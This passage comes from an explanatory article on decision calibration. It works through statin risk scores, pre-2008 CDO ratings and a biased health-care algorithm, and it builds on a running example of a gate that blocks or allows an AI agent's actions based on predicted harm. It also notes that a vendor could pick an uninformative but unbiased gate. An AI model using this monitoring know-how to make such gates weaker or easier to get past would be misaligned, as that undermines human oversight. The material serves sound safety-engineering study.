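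The 2026 guideline adopted PREVENT and lowered the thresholds to match. The table shows the guideline's approximate conversion between the two scales and the share of adults in each category, from Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026), *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*.

| Risk category | Old equations | Share of adults | PREVENT | Share of adults |
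|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | under 5% | 55.0% | under 3% | 56.8% |
| Borderline | 5% to 7.5% | 12.2% | 3% to 5% | 14.6% |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to 20% | 23.0% | 5% to 10% | 19.2% |
| High | 20% or more | 9.7% | 10% or more | 9.4% |

The predictions fell by almost half, but the risk categories stayed nearly the same size. Spitz and colleagues found that the share of adults eligible for statins still rose from 39.8% to 54.3%. The intermediate and high categories together shrank slightly, so most of the increase must come from other changes in the guideline. The guideline now also considers 30-year risk and chronic kidney disease, and its rule for using the predictions affected eligibility at least as much as the predictions did.

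Adjusting the treatment threshold can make up for inflated risk estimates only if they are inflated equally for everyone, and these were not. If the Kaiser overestimates applied equally at all levels of risk, a predicted 7.5% would mean an actual risk of about 4.5% for a White woman and 3.3% for a Black man. The inflated estimates also overstated how much a drug would help patients. For people with a predicted risk of 10.4% and an actual risk of 5.3%, a drug that cuts risk by a quarter would seem to prevent 26 heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 people, but would prevent only 13.

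### AAA ratings before 2008

Credit ratings grade debts by how likely they are to default, and AAA is the safest grade. Before 2008, banks pooled mortgages and sold claims on the payments in layers, called tranches, with the lower tranches taking the first losses. Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) did the same with pools of other debts, including mortgage securities. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how CDOs were rated. An analyst made assumptions about how often the debts in the pool would default, how much investors would recover and how strongly defaults would be correlated. A simulation then calculated how large the AAA tranche could be while keeping its probability of default below the agency's limit. The terms of a sale typically required each tranche to get a minimum rating, so the rating worked as a threshold.

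CDOs began to make large losses in mid-2007, and the agencies downgraded AAA tranches in large numbers over the next two years. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) puts write-downs by banks, insurers and asset managers at $520 billion. *Structured Credit Ratings*, by the consultancy Fideres, estimates that the AAA CDOs Standard & Poor's rated in 2006 defaulted at 5,000 times the predicted rate. This ratio should be treated with some caution because the predicted rate was close to zero, so a small change in it would change the ratio greatly. Even a smaller multiple, though, would be disastrous for an investor who relied on the rating.

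Errors this large are possible even when the prediction for each mortgage is right. Suppose a pool holds 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and its top tranche loses money only if more than 20 of them default. If the defaults are independent, the tranche has about a 1 in 50 million chance of losing money. Now suppose that house prices fall across the country in one period out of ten, and that each mortgage has a 23% chance of default when they fall and a 3% chance when they don't. Each mortgage's average chance of default is still 5%, but the top tranche now loses money about 7% of the time.

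Top tranches of other pools would fail in the same periods, so buying many of them would make an investor little safer. A good record would not be reassuring, because no top tranche loses anything in nine periods out of ten. Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, but these provided far fewer than 916 independent tests of the ratings.

In *CDO (Mis)Pricing*, Luo, Tang and Wang (2009) simulated a model in which a hidden common factor drives defaults and compared the results with the record of 279 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). They attributed part of the mispricing to wrong models of correlation and to short histories of the underlying debts. With their model and enough data, the rating agencies would have rated less of the debt AAA.

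*Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's disagreed considerably about default correlations and sometimes about the quality of the debts, but usually gave AAA ratings to tranches of the same size. An agency raised its ratings above its model's output when its competitor had made more lenient assumptions. Tranches with AAA ratings from both agencies defaulted more often than tranches with only one, so investors who paid extra for a second rating were not getting independent confirmation.

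The models were therefore only part of the problem. Griffin and Tang used data from one of the three major agencies to compare each CDO's AAA share with the share that the agency's own model supported. The actual share was larger in 84% of cases, and 12.1 percentage points larger on average. In the fifth of CDOs where the model supported the least AAA debt, it supported a share of 42.6%, and the agency approved 69.4%. Neither the managers' experience nor extra protections such as insurance explained these increases. The model's output was flawed but still more accurate than the final ratings, and CDOs with larger increases had more downgrades later.

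The agency also applied the wrong threshold. More than nine in ten of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met only its default standard for AA, the next grade down. This added another 2.7 percentage points of AAA debt. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its model and its published standards, the AAA tranches would have had an average rating of BBB and would have been worth 86 billion dollars less. They take the model's probabilities as correct, so their estimate covers only discretion and lax standards, and errors in the model would add to it. The 86 billion is based on prices at issue, while the 520 billion counts later write-downs across many kinds of debt, so the ratio of the two is not discretion's share of the losses.

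Incentives probably explain some of the discretion. An underwriter who disliked a proposed rating could pay a small fee and go to another agency. Underwriters also had free access to the agencies' software, so they could adjust a deal until it just qualified, much as the agent in the earlier example drafts ten plans and submits the one with the lowest estimated risk.

Poor ranking seems to have mattered less than bias, at least for the mortgage securities themselves. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2009), in *MBS ratings and the mortgage credit boom*, studied ratings from 2001 to 2007 and found that they correlated with later performance. But rating standards for debt of the same risk changed over time, so a given rating did not always correspond to the same probability of default.

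### An accurate prediction of the wrong quantity

Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so the systems use algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th.

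The algorithm was good at predicting how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, the average cost was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the median score, the costs were $5,147 and $4,995.

But the program was meant for people who were ill, and Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. The scores understated their illness because the health system spent 1,801 dollars less per patient each year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to discrimination and mistrust. The developer had left race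 out of the inputs, but this did not help because the bias was in the spending that the algorithm predicted.

Correcting the predicted costs would not have helped either, because the algorithm ranked patients well by cost but less well by need. The predictions were already nearly right. A rule that selects the top 3% also depends only on the order of the predictions, so doubling every one would select the same patients.

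To test this explanation, the researchers trained new models the same way on the same data, changing only the outcome each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, such as those from emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. This is stronger causal evidence than anyone has for the statin equations or the credit ratings, where several things changed at once.

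The study's larger and best-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaces healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the margin are equally ill. The simulation uses each patient's actual health in the year being predicted, which no algorithm could know in advance, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what a different target could achieve. Neither figure measures how much anyone's health suffered from missing the program.

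Doctors made the final decision on most enrollments but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

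The new target may also differ from what matters, which is how much the program would help each patient. The developers assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that such assumptions often fail. A student who is very likely to drop out of school because they plan to move to another city would benefit less from extra help than one who is struggling in class.

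The gate could have the same problem. Suppose its developers trained it on incident reports, and people reported only half of the harm from actions in group B. The gate would learn to predict a 4% risk for those actions when the actual rate was 8%. Checking its predictions against more reports of the same kind would not reveal the error, because the predictions would match the reports.

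## Predictions that are unbiased for each decision

When a gate either allows or blocks actions, the average predicted risk among the actions it allows should equal the share that do harm, and the same should hold among the actions it blocks. This property is decision-conditioned unbiasedness, called "decision calibration" in the literature, and Zhao, Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021). It is stricter than overall unbiasedness, which only requires the average across all actions to be correct, and weaker than calibration, which requires the average to be correct at every predicted value.

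As a formula, the condition is that for every action *a*,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-p)\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{the system chooses } a\}\bigr]=0$$

Here *y* is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't, *p* is the predicted risk, and the last factor is 1 when the system chooses *a* and 0 otherwise. The system chooses as if the prediction were correct, so its losses determine which cases go into which average. The gate chooses "allow" for every prediction below 5% and "block" for the rest.

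The gate fails both conditions. It predicts 180 harms among the actions it allows, but the actual number is 300. Among the actions it blocks, it predicts 300, but the actual number is 180. Suppose it instead predicted 1% for group A, 6% for group B and 24% for group C. It would then allow group A, with 60 predicted and 60 actual harms, and block the other two groups, with 420 predicted and 420 actual harms. Both conditions would hold, even though the prediction would be 2 percentage points too low for group B and 6 too high for group C. The gate would lose 5,200, the same as with correct risks.

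With only three predicted values, the gate needs two correct averages for decision-conditioned unbiasedness and three for calibration. The difference is much larger when a system predicts several things at once. Suppose the gate gave separate probabilities for ten kinds of harm, such as deleted files and leaked passwords, each rounded to the nearest 10%. There would be 11<sup>10</sup>, or about 26 billion, possible predictions, and calibration would require correct averages for each one that the gate used. Decision-conditioned unbiasedness would require ten averages for each of the two actions, or 20 in total. Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, consider it a serious shortcoming of calibration that the data and computation it requires grow exponentially with the number of quantities predicted.

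### No gain from swapping actions

Swap regret is how much a decision maker would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. For the gate, it measures how much lower the loss would have been if the gate had blocked everything it allowed, or allowed everything it blocked. If a system acts on predictions that are unbiased for each decision, no such replacement can reduce its loss.

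The proof starts with all the cases in which the system chose action *a*, and any alternative *b*. The loss from *b* is *c<sub>b</sub>* + *r<sub>b</sub>y*, where *c<sub>b</sub>* is fixed and *r<sub>b</sub>y* is proportional to the outcome *y*.

1. The average actual loss from *b* in these cases would be *c<sub>b</sub>* + *r<sub>b</sub>* × (average outcome).
2. The average outcome equals the average prediction, so this is also the average loss that the predictions imply for *b*. The same is true of *a*.
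3. In every one of these cases, the predictions implied a loss from *a* no higher than the loss from *b*, because that is why the system chose *a*. The average implied loss from *a* is therefore no higher either, and by step 2 neither is the average actual loss.

Step 1 requires the loss to be linear in the outcome. Otherwise the average loss would depend on how the outcomes vary as well as on their average. When the only outcomes are harm and no harm, this assumption always holds, because a straight line can pass through any two points. For the gate, allowing has *c* = 0 and *r* = 20, and blocking has *c* = 1 and *r* = 0. The assumption can fail when the outcome is an amount, such as the number of records leaked.

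The stricter gate described earlier allowed 500 actions at a predicted risk of 2%, but 22% of them were harmful, and blocking all 500 would have saved 1,700. Unbiased predictions would have prevented this, because the actual rate of harm among the allowed actions would have been below the threshold.

However, the original gate also has no swap regret, despite failing both conditions. Blocking the 9,000 actions it allowed would have raised the loss on them from 6,000 to 9,000, and allowing the 1,000 it blocked would have raised the loss on those from 1,000 to 3,600. Zero swap regret is therefore a fairly weak requirement, since the gate meets it while losing 1,800 more than it would with correct risks.

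Real predictions meet the conditions only approximately. An action's weighted error is the average error in the cases where the system chooses it, multiplied by the share of all cases they make up. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* that if this weighted error is at most *ε* for every action, swap regret is at most 2*L*|*A*|*ε*, where |*A*| is the number of actions and *L* is the most a loss can change per unit of outcome. For the stricter gate, *ε* is 0.01, *L* is 20 and there are two actions, so the bound is 0.8 per case, or 8,000 in total. The bound is well above the actual swap regret of 1,700, but it shrinks in proportion to *ε*.

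### Losses that users can know in advance

Zhao and colleagues had in mind a company that sells one set of predictions to many hospitals, each with its own treatments and losses. Their definition starts from a set of loss functions, each with a decision rule that would be optimal if the predictions were correct. For every combination of a loss function and one of these rules, the average loss calculated from the predictions must equal the actual average loss.

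This gives each hospital two guarantees. It knows its average loss before any outcomes arrive, and it cannot reduce that loss by switching to a rule designed for another loss function in the set. The second guarantee holds because the hospital's own rule has the lowest calculated loss, and calculated losses equal actual losses for both rules.

The set has to include the right losses, though. Suppose the gate predicted 3% for group A, 4% for group B and 18% for group C. It would allow groups A and B, with 300 predicted and 300 actual harms, and block group C, with 180 predicted and 180 actual harms. These predictions are unbiased for both of the gate's decisions, and the gate loses 7,000, as predicted. A second user loses 28 from a harmful action, so this user's threshold is about 3.6% and they would also block group B. If the gate used that rule, its loss would fall to 5,200. The guarantee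 doesn't cover this comparison because the predictions are biased for the second user, who would allow only group A and find 60 harms there instead of the predicted 180. If the predictions had been unbiased for both users, neither could have reduced its loss by using the other's rule.

Knowing losses in advance is useful because outcomes often arrive late or not at all. A hospital, for example, may be unable to follow up all its patients. Zhao and colleagues compared calculated and actual losses using a neural network that sorted images of skin lesions into seven categories and a hypothetical hospital that decided whether to treat each patient. The actual loss was generally much greater than the loss calculated from the network's probabilities. After the researchers corrected the probabilities for decision-related bias, the two nearly matched.

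For a single loss function, Zhao and colleagues' definition compares only total losses, so it can miss a bad decision like the needless blocking of group C in the earlier example, where the recorded losses matched the predictions. Noarov and colleagues' version, given above, has a separate condition for each action and excludes this case. As Lu, Roth and Shi (2025) explain in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, separate conditions make the calculated losses correct for the actions the system didn't choose as well as for the one it did, and ruling out swap regret requires both.

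Zhao and colleagues also show that common kinds of calibration are special cases of their definition. Many machine learning papers check only "confidence calibration", meaning that when a model gives its most likely label a probability of 80%, the label is right 80% of the time. This is equivalent to unbiasedness for users who either accept the model's label or decline to answer at a fixed loss. It does not guarantee unbiasedness for a user like the gate, whose decision depends on the probability of harm even when "harmless" is the most likely label. Full calibration is equivalent to unbiasedness for all loss functions. For the intermediate case of loss functions with at most *K* actions, Zhao and colleagues prove that a predictor can be approximately unbiased for all of them, using a number of labelled cases that grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, with *K* and the number of classes.

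### Caution when only the guarantee is known

With predictions of 3%, 4% and 18%, the gate could have saved 1,800 by blocking everything at 4% or above. Swap regret doesn't include this saving because it only measures the effect of replacing every "allow" with the same alternative, and the better rule blocks the 4% group while still allowing the 3% group. Should a careful user who has unbiased predictions still act on them as if they were correct?

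Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, first released in October 2025, prove that acting on the predictions is the rule that does best in the worst case. Their user knows the predictions and the guarantee but nothing else about the actual rates of harm, so the worst case can be any set of actual rates that the guarantee permits.

For the gate, the guarantee fixes the total number of harms in groups A and B at 300 but doesn't determine how they are split between the groups. The table compares the total losses for three possible splits.

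| Actual rates in A and B | Act on the predictions (allow both) | Block group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 8% | 7,000 | 5,200 |
| 3% and 4% | 7,000 | 7,600 |
| 5% and 0% | 7,000 | 10,000 |

Acting on the predictions produces the same loss in every row, while blocking group B could reduce the loss by 1,800 or increase it by 3,000. The general proof uses the same two facts. With linear losses, the average loss from acting on the predictions depends only on the average outcome for each action, which the guarantee fixes. The guarantee also always permits the case where every prediction is exactly right, and in that case no other rule can do better. Any other rule's worst case is therefore at least as bad as that of acting on the predictions.

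If the predictions pass additional tests, acting on them is still the best cautious rule. The same predictions can also meet the conditions for several users at once. If the conditions hold only to within *ε*, measured as before, the worst case from acting on the predictions is at most *mLε* worse than that of any other rule, where *m* is the number of actions. For the gate, an error of 10 harms per 10,000 actions in each average would make this bound 0.04 per action, or 400 per 10,000 actions.

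The theorem applies to decisions made without further evidence. Someone who had counted harms separately in groups A and B would know that the first row of the table was the true one, and should block group B. The worst case also assumes that the guarantee still holds. If the agent started proposing new kinds of action and the averages changed, the loss could exceed 7,000.

If a user has only the weaker guarantee that predictions are unbiased overall, the cautious rule is to ignore the individual predictions and treat every case as having the average risk. For the original gate, that means allowing all 10,000 actions at an average risk of 4.8%, for a loss of 9,600. Acting on the gate's predictions could have lost 10,600 if all 480 harms had been among the allowed actions. The actual loss was 7,000, which is 2,600 less than under the cautious rule. With no guarantee, the cautious rule is to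 block everything, for a loss of 10,000.

Kiyani and colleagues' experiments used another weak guarantee, that a model's errors are uncorrelated with its predictions. Many models satisfy it without any correction. It holds if the model's last layer is linear and its developers train it to minimize squared error until no small change to that layer would reduce the error. The researchers trained small neural networks on two public datasets. One network predicted daily demand for shared bicycles, and the decision was whether to provide 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 times the normal capacity. The other predicted house values in California, and the decision was how much to invest. They compared acting on the predictions with the cautious rule for this guarantee, first on ordinary test data and then on outcomes they altered to be as bad as possible for one rule or the other, within the limits of the guarantee.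 Higher numbers are better.

| Test outcomes | Bicycles: act on predictions | Bicycles: cautious rule | Housing: act on predictions | Housing: cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst for the cautious rule | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Worst for acting on predictions | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

Under ordinary conditions, the cautious rule lowered the average payoff by about 2% for bicycles and 4% for housing. In the worst case for acting on the predictions, it raised the payoff by about 5% for bicycles and 7% for housing. The gains are weak evidence about the real world, because the researchers constructed the bad outcomes from the same theory that produced the cautious rule. The losses are small, and they are more informative because they come from unaltered data. If a developer can correct the predictions until they are unbiased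 for each decision, the cautious rule is the same as acting on the predictions, so there is no need to choose between them.

### Many users and unknown losses

If a developer knows the users' losses, one predictor can serve all of them by meeting each user's conditions. Ten users with two actions each would need at most 20 correct averages. Noarov and colleagues show how to make a sequence of forecasts that approximately meets any such list of conditions, even if an adversary picks the outcomes. The error they can guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the number of conditions, so forecasts for a long list are guaranteed to be almost as accurate as forecasts for a short one.

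When the prediction is a single probability of harm, each action is best over one unbroken range of predictions, even if the developer doesn't know the losses that determine the range. Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, therefore require the predictions to be unbiased over every range. With 100 possible predicted values there are 5,050 ranges, and every user's decisions correspond to a few of them, whatever the losses or the number of actions.

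A range can contain just one value, so predictions with exactly zero bias over every range would be fully calibrated. Requiring low bias over ranges has an advantage over requiring calibration when the errors are small but not zero. Calibration error adds up the sizes of the errors at all the predicted values, while a user with two actions is affected only by the total error in each of two ranges, where errors in opposite directions cancel. Roth and Shi prove that every user's average swap regret then shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of forecasts. No method can guarantee that calibration error will shrink that fast against an adversary.

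This approach becomes harder with more predicted quantities. With two, the ranges become polygons, and Roth and Shi's guarantee improves more slowly as forecasts accumulate. With more than two, there are far too many shapes to list, so they assume a limit on the number of actions and consider users who switch gradually between actions near a threshold. Their method then needs much less data than calibration does, but its computation still grows exponentially with the number of quantities.

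They need users to switch gradually because otherwise a tiny change in losses can destroy the guarantee. In a version of their example, the predicted risk alternates between 49% and 51%, and harm always follows a prediction of 49% and never follows one of 51%. A user who takes precautions at 49% or above takes them every time. The average prediction and the actual rate of harm are both 50%, so the predictions are unbiased for that user's only decision. A user with a threshold of 50% makes the wrong decision every time and has the largest possible swap regret. Yet on a scale from 0 to 1, the two users' payoffs never differ by more than 0.02. A developer who has checked a gate for one set of losses should check it again if the losses change even slightly, unless the predictions are unbiased over every range.

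### Groups and other rules

Predictions can be unbiased for each decision overall but too high for one group and too low for another. *Multicalibration* requires calibration within each of many groups, which may overlap. If the set of decisions is known, the predictions only need to be right on average for each action within each group, so 50 groups and two actions give 100 conditions. Noarov and colleagues show that users then have no swap regret in any of the groups. The heart risk equations discussed earlier needed something like this, because the size of their overestimates differed by race and sex. The guarantee only covers groups that the developer has specified, and the developer needs enough labelled cases from each group to check it.

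Lu and colleagues extend the idea to comparisons with other decision rules, including rules that use information besides the prediction. Suppose an engineer proposes replacing the gate with a rule that blocks every command that deletes files. To rule out any gain from this change, the predictions must be unbiased for each *combination* of choices, such as the cases that the gate allows and the engineer's rule would block. These cases all have predicted risks below 5%, so if the predictions are unbiased among them, the actual rate is also below 5% and the gate was right, on average, to allow them. Comparing the gate with a thousand such rules would take up to 4,000 conditions, because each rule creates four combinations.

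### Losses that are not proportional to the outcome

Suppose a company predicts how many customer records an agent's action will leak, and would survive a leak of 100 records but not 1,000. One type of action always leaks 50 records. Another leaks 1,000 records one time in 20 and otherwise none. Both leak 50 on average, so a prediction of 50 is unbiased for both, but only the second type could ruin the company. Unbiased predictions of the average don't help here because the company's loss is not linear in the number of records leaked.

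A simple solution is to predict the probability of leaking more than, say, 500 records instead. The loss here is linear in that probability, so predicting it restores the guarantee. Lu and colleagues generalize this by predicting a set of basis quantities whose combinations closely approximate every loss function of interest. This covers risk-averse users, who weigh a large loss more heavily than several small ones with the same total.

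The amount of data needed depends on the number of basis quantities. For general loss functions that don't change too abruptly, the amount grows exponentially with the number of outcome dimensions, which is the problem that decision-conditioned unbiasedness was supposed to avoid. Lu and colleagues obtain better results for some families of functions that economists use. For one family, in which more of one good can partly make up for a shortage of another, the amount grows only polynomially. Kiyani and colleagues also mention the basis approach as a way to extend their theorem, but warn that the number of basis quantities is not always small enough to be practical.

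### Unbiased predictions that are not useful

A gate that predicts 4.8% for every action is calibrated, so it is also unbiased for its only decision, which is to allow. It has no swap regret, because allowing everything loses 9,600 and blocking everything would lose 10,000. The original gate is neither calibrated nor unbiased for each decision, but it loses only 7,000 because its predictions separate group C from the rest.

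Developers therefore need to check how informative predictions are, as well as whether they are unbiased. Zhao and colleagues point out that a constant prediction meets their definition, so they also require that correcting a predictor not increase its squared error, the average of (*y* − *p*)². The original gate has a slightly lower squared error than the constant prediction, 0.0447 compared with 0.0457, and correct risks for each group would lower it to 0.0428. A developer should start with the most informative predictor available and remove its bias, instead of searching for any predictor that passes the test.

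The person supplying the predictions may also prefer an uninformative predictor. Tang and colleagues study a sender who wants to influence other people's decisions, such as a government agency that publishes forecasts of farming conditions to steer farmers' choice of crops. The sender's predictions must be approximately unbiased for each of the farmers' decisions, so the farmers have little or no swap regret. Among the predictors that meet this condition, the sender can choose the one that best serves its own aims, and Tang and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding it. Similarly, a vendor paid for each task an agent completed would prefer the gate that predicts 4.8% for everything, and could truthfully advertise it as unbiased for each decision.

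### Individual cases and extra information

Like calibration, the guarantee holds on average, and Zhao and colleagues caution against applying it to individual decisions. In a 2024 blog post, Jessica Hullman explains why this matters for doctors, who may have to show that a particular decision was not negligent. Evidence that predictions are right on average doesn't show that the doctor made the best decision for that patient with the information available.

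Hullman also stresses that even when predictions are fully calibrated, acting on them is optimal only for someone who has no other information. That may be true of an automated gate, but a human reviewer usually has other information, and one of the main reasons for involving people is the hope that they have information the model lacks.

A reviewer with extra information can do better by departing from the prediction, but may find it hard to tell when to do so. Suppose a gate predicts a 1% risk for each of 1,000 actions and a 3% risk for each of another 1,000, and both predictions are calibrated. A reviewer looks at each action and is either worried or calm.

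| Predicted risk | Reviewer | Actions | Harmful | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | calm | 950 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 1% | worried | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 3% | calm | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 3% | worried | 500 | 20 | 4% |

When the predicted risk is 3%, the reviewer's worry is usually about something the model has already taken into account, but at 1% it is more likely to be about something the model missed. With the gate's 5% threshold, the best policy is to block only the 50 actions that worry the reviewer despite a prediction of 1%, for a total loss of 750. But this means blocking a worrying action at 1% and allowing an equally worrying one at 3%, which few sensible people would do. Among rules that never become less cautious as the predicted risk or the worry increases, the best is to allow everything, for a loss of 800, so the reviewer's knowledge does not reduce the loss.

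Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that such situations exist even when the predictions are perfectly calibrated and the person's worry is a sensible guide to risk. They also prove that the problem disappears if the actual rate never falls as the prediction and the person's estimate rise. Multicalibration across groups defined by the person's level of confidence is enough to achieve this. In the example, the predictions would become the four rates in the last column, and the reviewer could act on them directly. But the model would need the reviewer's level of worry as an input.

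*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a later experiment with 703 people that tested whether this makes a practical difference. Each participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the color of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red, and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three of the four groups. The researchers varied which cards people saw so that participants' own impressions matched the AI's probability well in two of these groups and badly in the third. Among people whose first guess was not the best one, those in the two well-matched groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess.

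The fourth group saw the same selection of cards as the badly matched group, but with probabilities the researchers had adjusted by multicalibration, using data from 302 other participants. This reduced the worst mismatch from 0.20 to 0.12, but people made the best final guess only about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for an improvement was strong among people whose first guess had been right and weak among the others. This comparison is the better guide to what correcting an AI's probabilities can achieve, because a developer can adjust the probabilities but usually can't choose what the reviewer sees.

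## Algorithms that remove decision-relevant bias

Correcting predictions once is often not enough to make them unbiased for each decision, because the system uses those same predictions to choose its actions. If a developer raises the predicted risks of the actions a gate allows, some of those actions may cross the threshold. The gate then blocks them, and the average predicted risk of the actions it still allows is wrong again. Zhao and colleagues solve this by repeating the correction until the averages are right for the choices the corrected predictions lead to.

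### Correcting predictions on held-out data

The method needs held-out data, meaning labelled cases that the developer did not use to build the predictor. If the developer knows the system's losses, each round has four steps:

1. Sort the cases by the action the system chooses.
2. In each set, subtract the average predicted risk from the actual rate of harm.
3. Add the difference to every prediction in the set, replacing any result below 0 or above 1 with the nearest limit.
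4. Recompute the choices. Stop if the average error in each new set, weighted by its share of the cases, is within a chosen tolerance. Otherwise, start again.

The gate needs two rounds.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Squared error | Loss implied by the predictions | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1%, allow | 4%, allow | 30%, block | 0.0447 | 4,600 | 7,000 |
| After round one | 2.33%, allow | 5.33%, block | 18%, block | 0.0431 | 6,800 | 5,200 |
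| After round two | 1%, allow | 7.33%, block | 20%, block | 0.0428 | 5,200 | 5,200 |
| Actual rate of harm | 1% | 8% | 18% | | | |

The original gate predicts 120 too few harms among the 9,000 actions it allows, so round one adds 1.33 percentage points to each of those predictions. It predicts 120 too many among the 1,000 actions it blocks, so round one subtracts 12 points from each of those. Group B's predicted risk is now above the 5% threshold, so the gate blocks it.

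The gate still allows group A, whose prediction is now 1.33 points too high, and round two takes those points off again. Groups B and C together have 340 predicted and 420 actual harms among 4,000 actions, so both their predictions go up by 2 points. The choices stay the same and both averages are correct, so the process stops.

All the decisions were already right after round one, but the owner would have expected to lose 6,800. Round two corrects that expectation but makes the prediction for group C worse, from exactly right to 2 points too high, because the method checks only the average over everything the gate blocks. At the end, the predictions for B and C are both miscalibrated.

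To predict the risk of a new action, the developer applies the stored corrections in order. If the original prediction is 4%, the first step adds 1.33 percentage points because the original gate would allow the action, and the second adds 2 percentage points because the gate would now block it.

### Why the process stops

If the average error in a set is *d*, adding *s* to every prediction changes the set's average squared error by *s*² − 2*sd*. Setting *s* = *d* lowers it the most, by *d*². The average squared error over all cases therefore falls by *d*² times the set's share of them. In round one, it falls by 0.9 × 0.0133² + 0.1 × 0.12² = 0.0016. Replacing a prediction outside the range from 0 to 1 with the nearest limit also lowers the squared error, because the outcome is always 0 or 1. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2025) gives a similar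 proof that also covers several predicted quantities.

A round runs only if some set's weighted error exceeds the tolerance *ε*, and it lowers the squared error by more than *ε*². Since squared error cannot fall below zero, the number of rounds is at most the starting squared error divided by *ε*². For a tolerance of 10 harms per 10,000 actions, the bound for the gate is 44,700 rounds, which is a poor guide to the actual running time. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar bound for any number of actions, and about five rounds were enough in their skin-lesion experiment.

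Because the squared error falls, the method also cannot end up predicting 4.8% for everything, which would have a higher squared error than the original gate.

These guarantees are exact only on the held-out data. With 1,000 labelled actions instead of 10,000, the 1.33-point correction would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. About one time in four, it would be too small to move group B over the threshold. The process would then stop with both averages correct on the sample and group B still allowed.

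Every round also reuses the same labels, so later rounds can fit chance patterns. Du and colleagues require data that was not used to build the predictors. They also round each correction to a fixed grid. The process can then produce only a finite number of predictors, so they can calculate a sample size large enough for all of them at once.

### When the developer doesn't know the losses

Zhao and colleagues designed their algorithm for users whose losses are unknown. In each round, the algorithm searches all the decision rules that would be optimal for some loss function with a given number of actions, finds the rule with the largest total error, and corrects the predictions for that rule.

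For a single probability and two actions, this means searching over thresholds. If the algorithm starts from the gate's original predictions, its first two rounds are the same as before. The search then finds that the predictions would still be biased for a user with a threshold between 7.33% and 20%. Two more rounds bring the predictions to 1%, 7.89% and 18.33%, and further rounds move them closer to the actual rates. Removing bias for every possible threshold pushes the predictions towards full calibration, which wasn't necessary for the gate.

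With many classes, there are too many rules to try them all. Zhao and colleagues therefore let each case count partly towards several actions. The total error then changes smoothly with the rule, so they can use gradient descent to search for the worst rule. Predictions that pass this softened test also pass the original, but gradient descent may miss the worst rule.

A fast exact search is unlikely to replace it. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that this form of calibration is computationally inefficient. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) reports that the computation needed to measure it grows exponentially with the number of classes, even for users with two actions. A developer with a short list of known losses avoids this problem because they can check each action directly.

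Softening helps in another way when losses are not proportional to the outcome and the developer has to predict many basis quantities. Tang, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, prove that if users always pick the action that looks best, even checking the condition takes a sample that grows with the number of quantities. If users instead choose at random between actions that look almost equally good, the sample size does not depend on that number.

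### Tests on image classifiers

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues tested their algorithm on image classifiers that are now old. For the skin-lesion images described earlier, they used a DenseNet-121 network with about 90% accuracy. They set aside about 15% of the images for correcting the predictions and 10% for testing. The two baselines were temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a network's scores with a single number, and Dirichlet calibration, which learns a more flexible correction of the class probabilities. The researchers applied temperature scaling first in every case.

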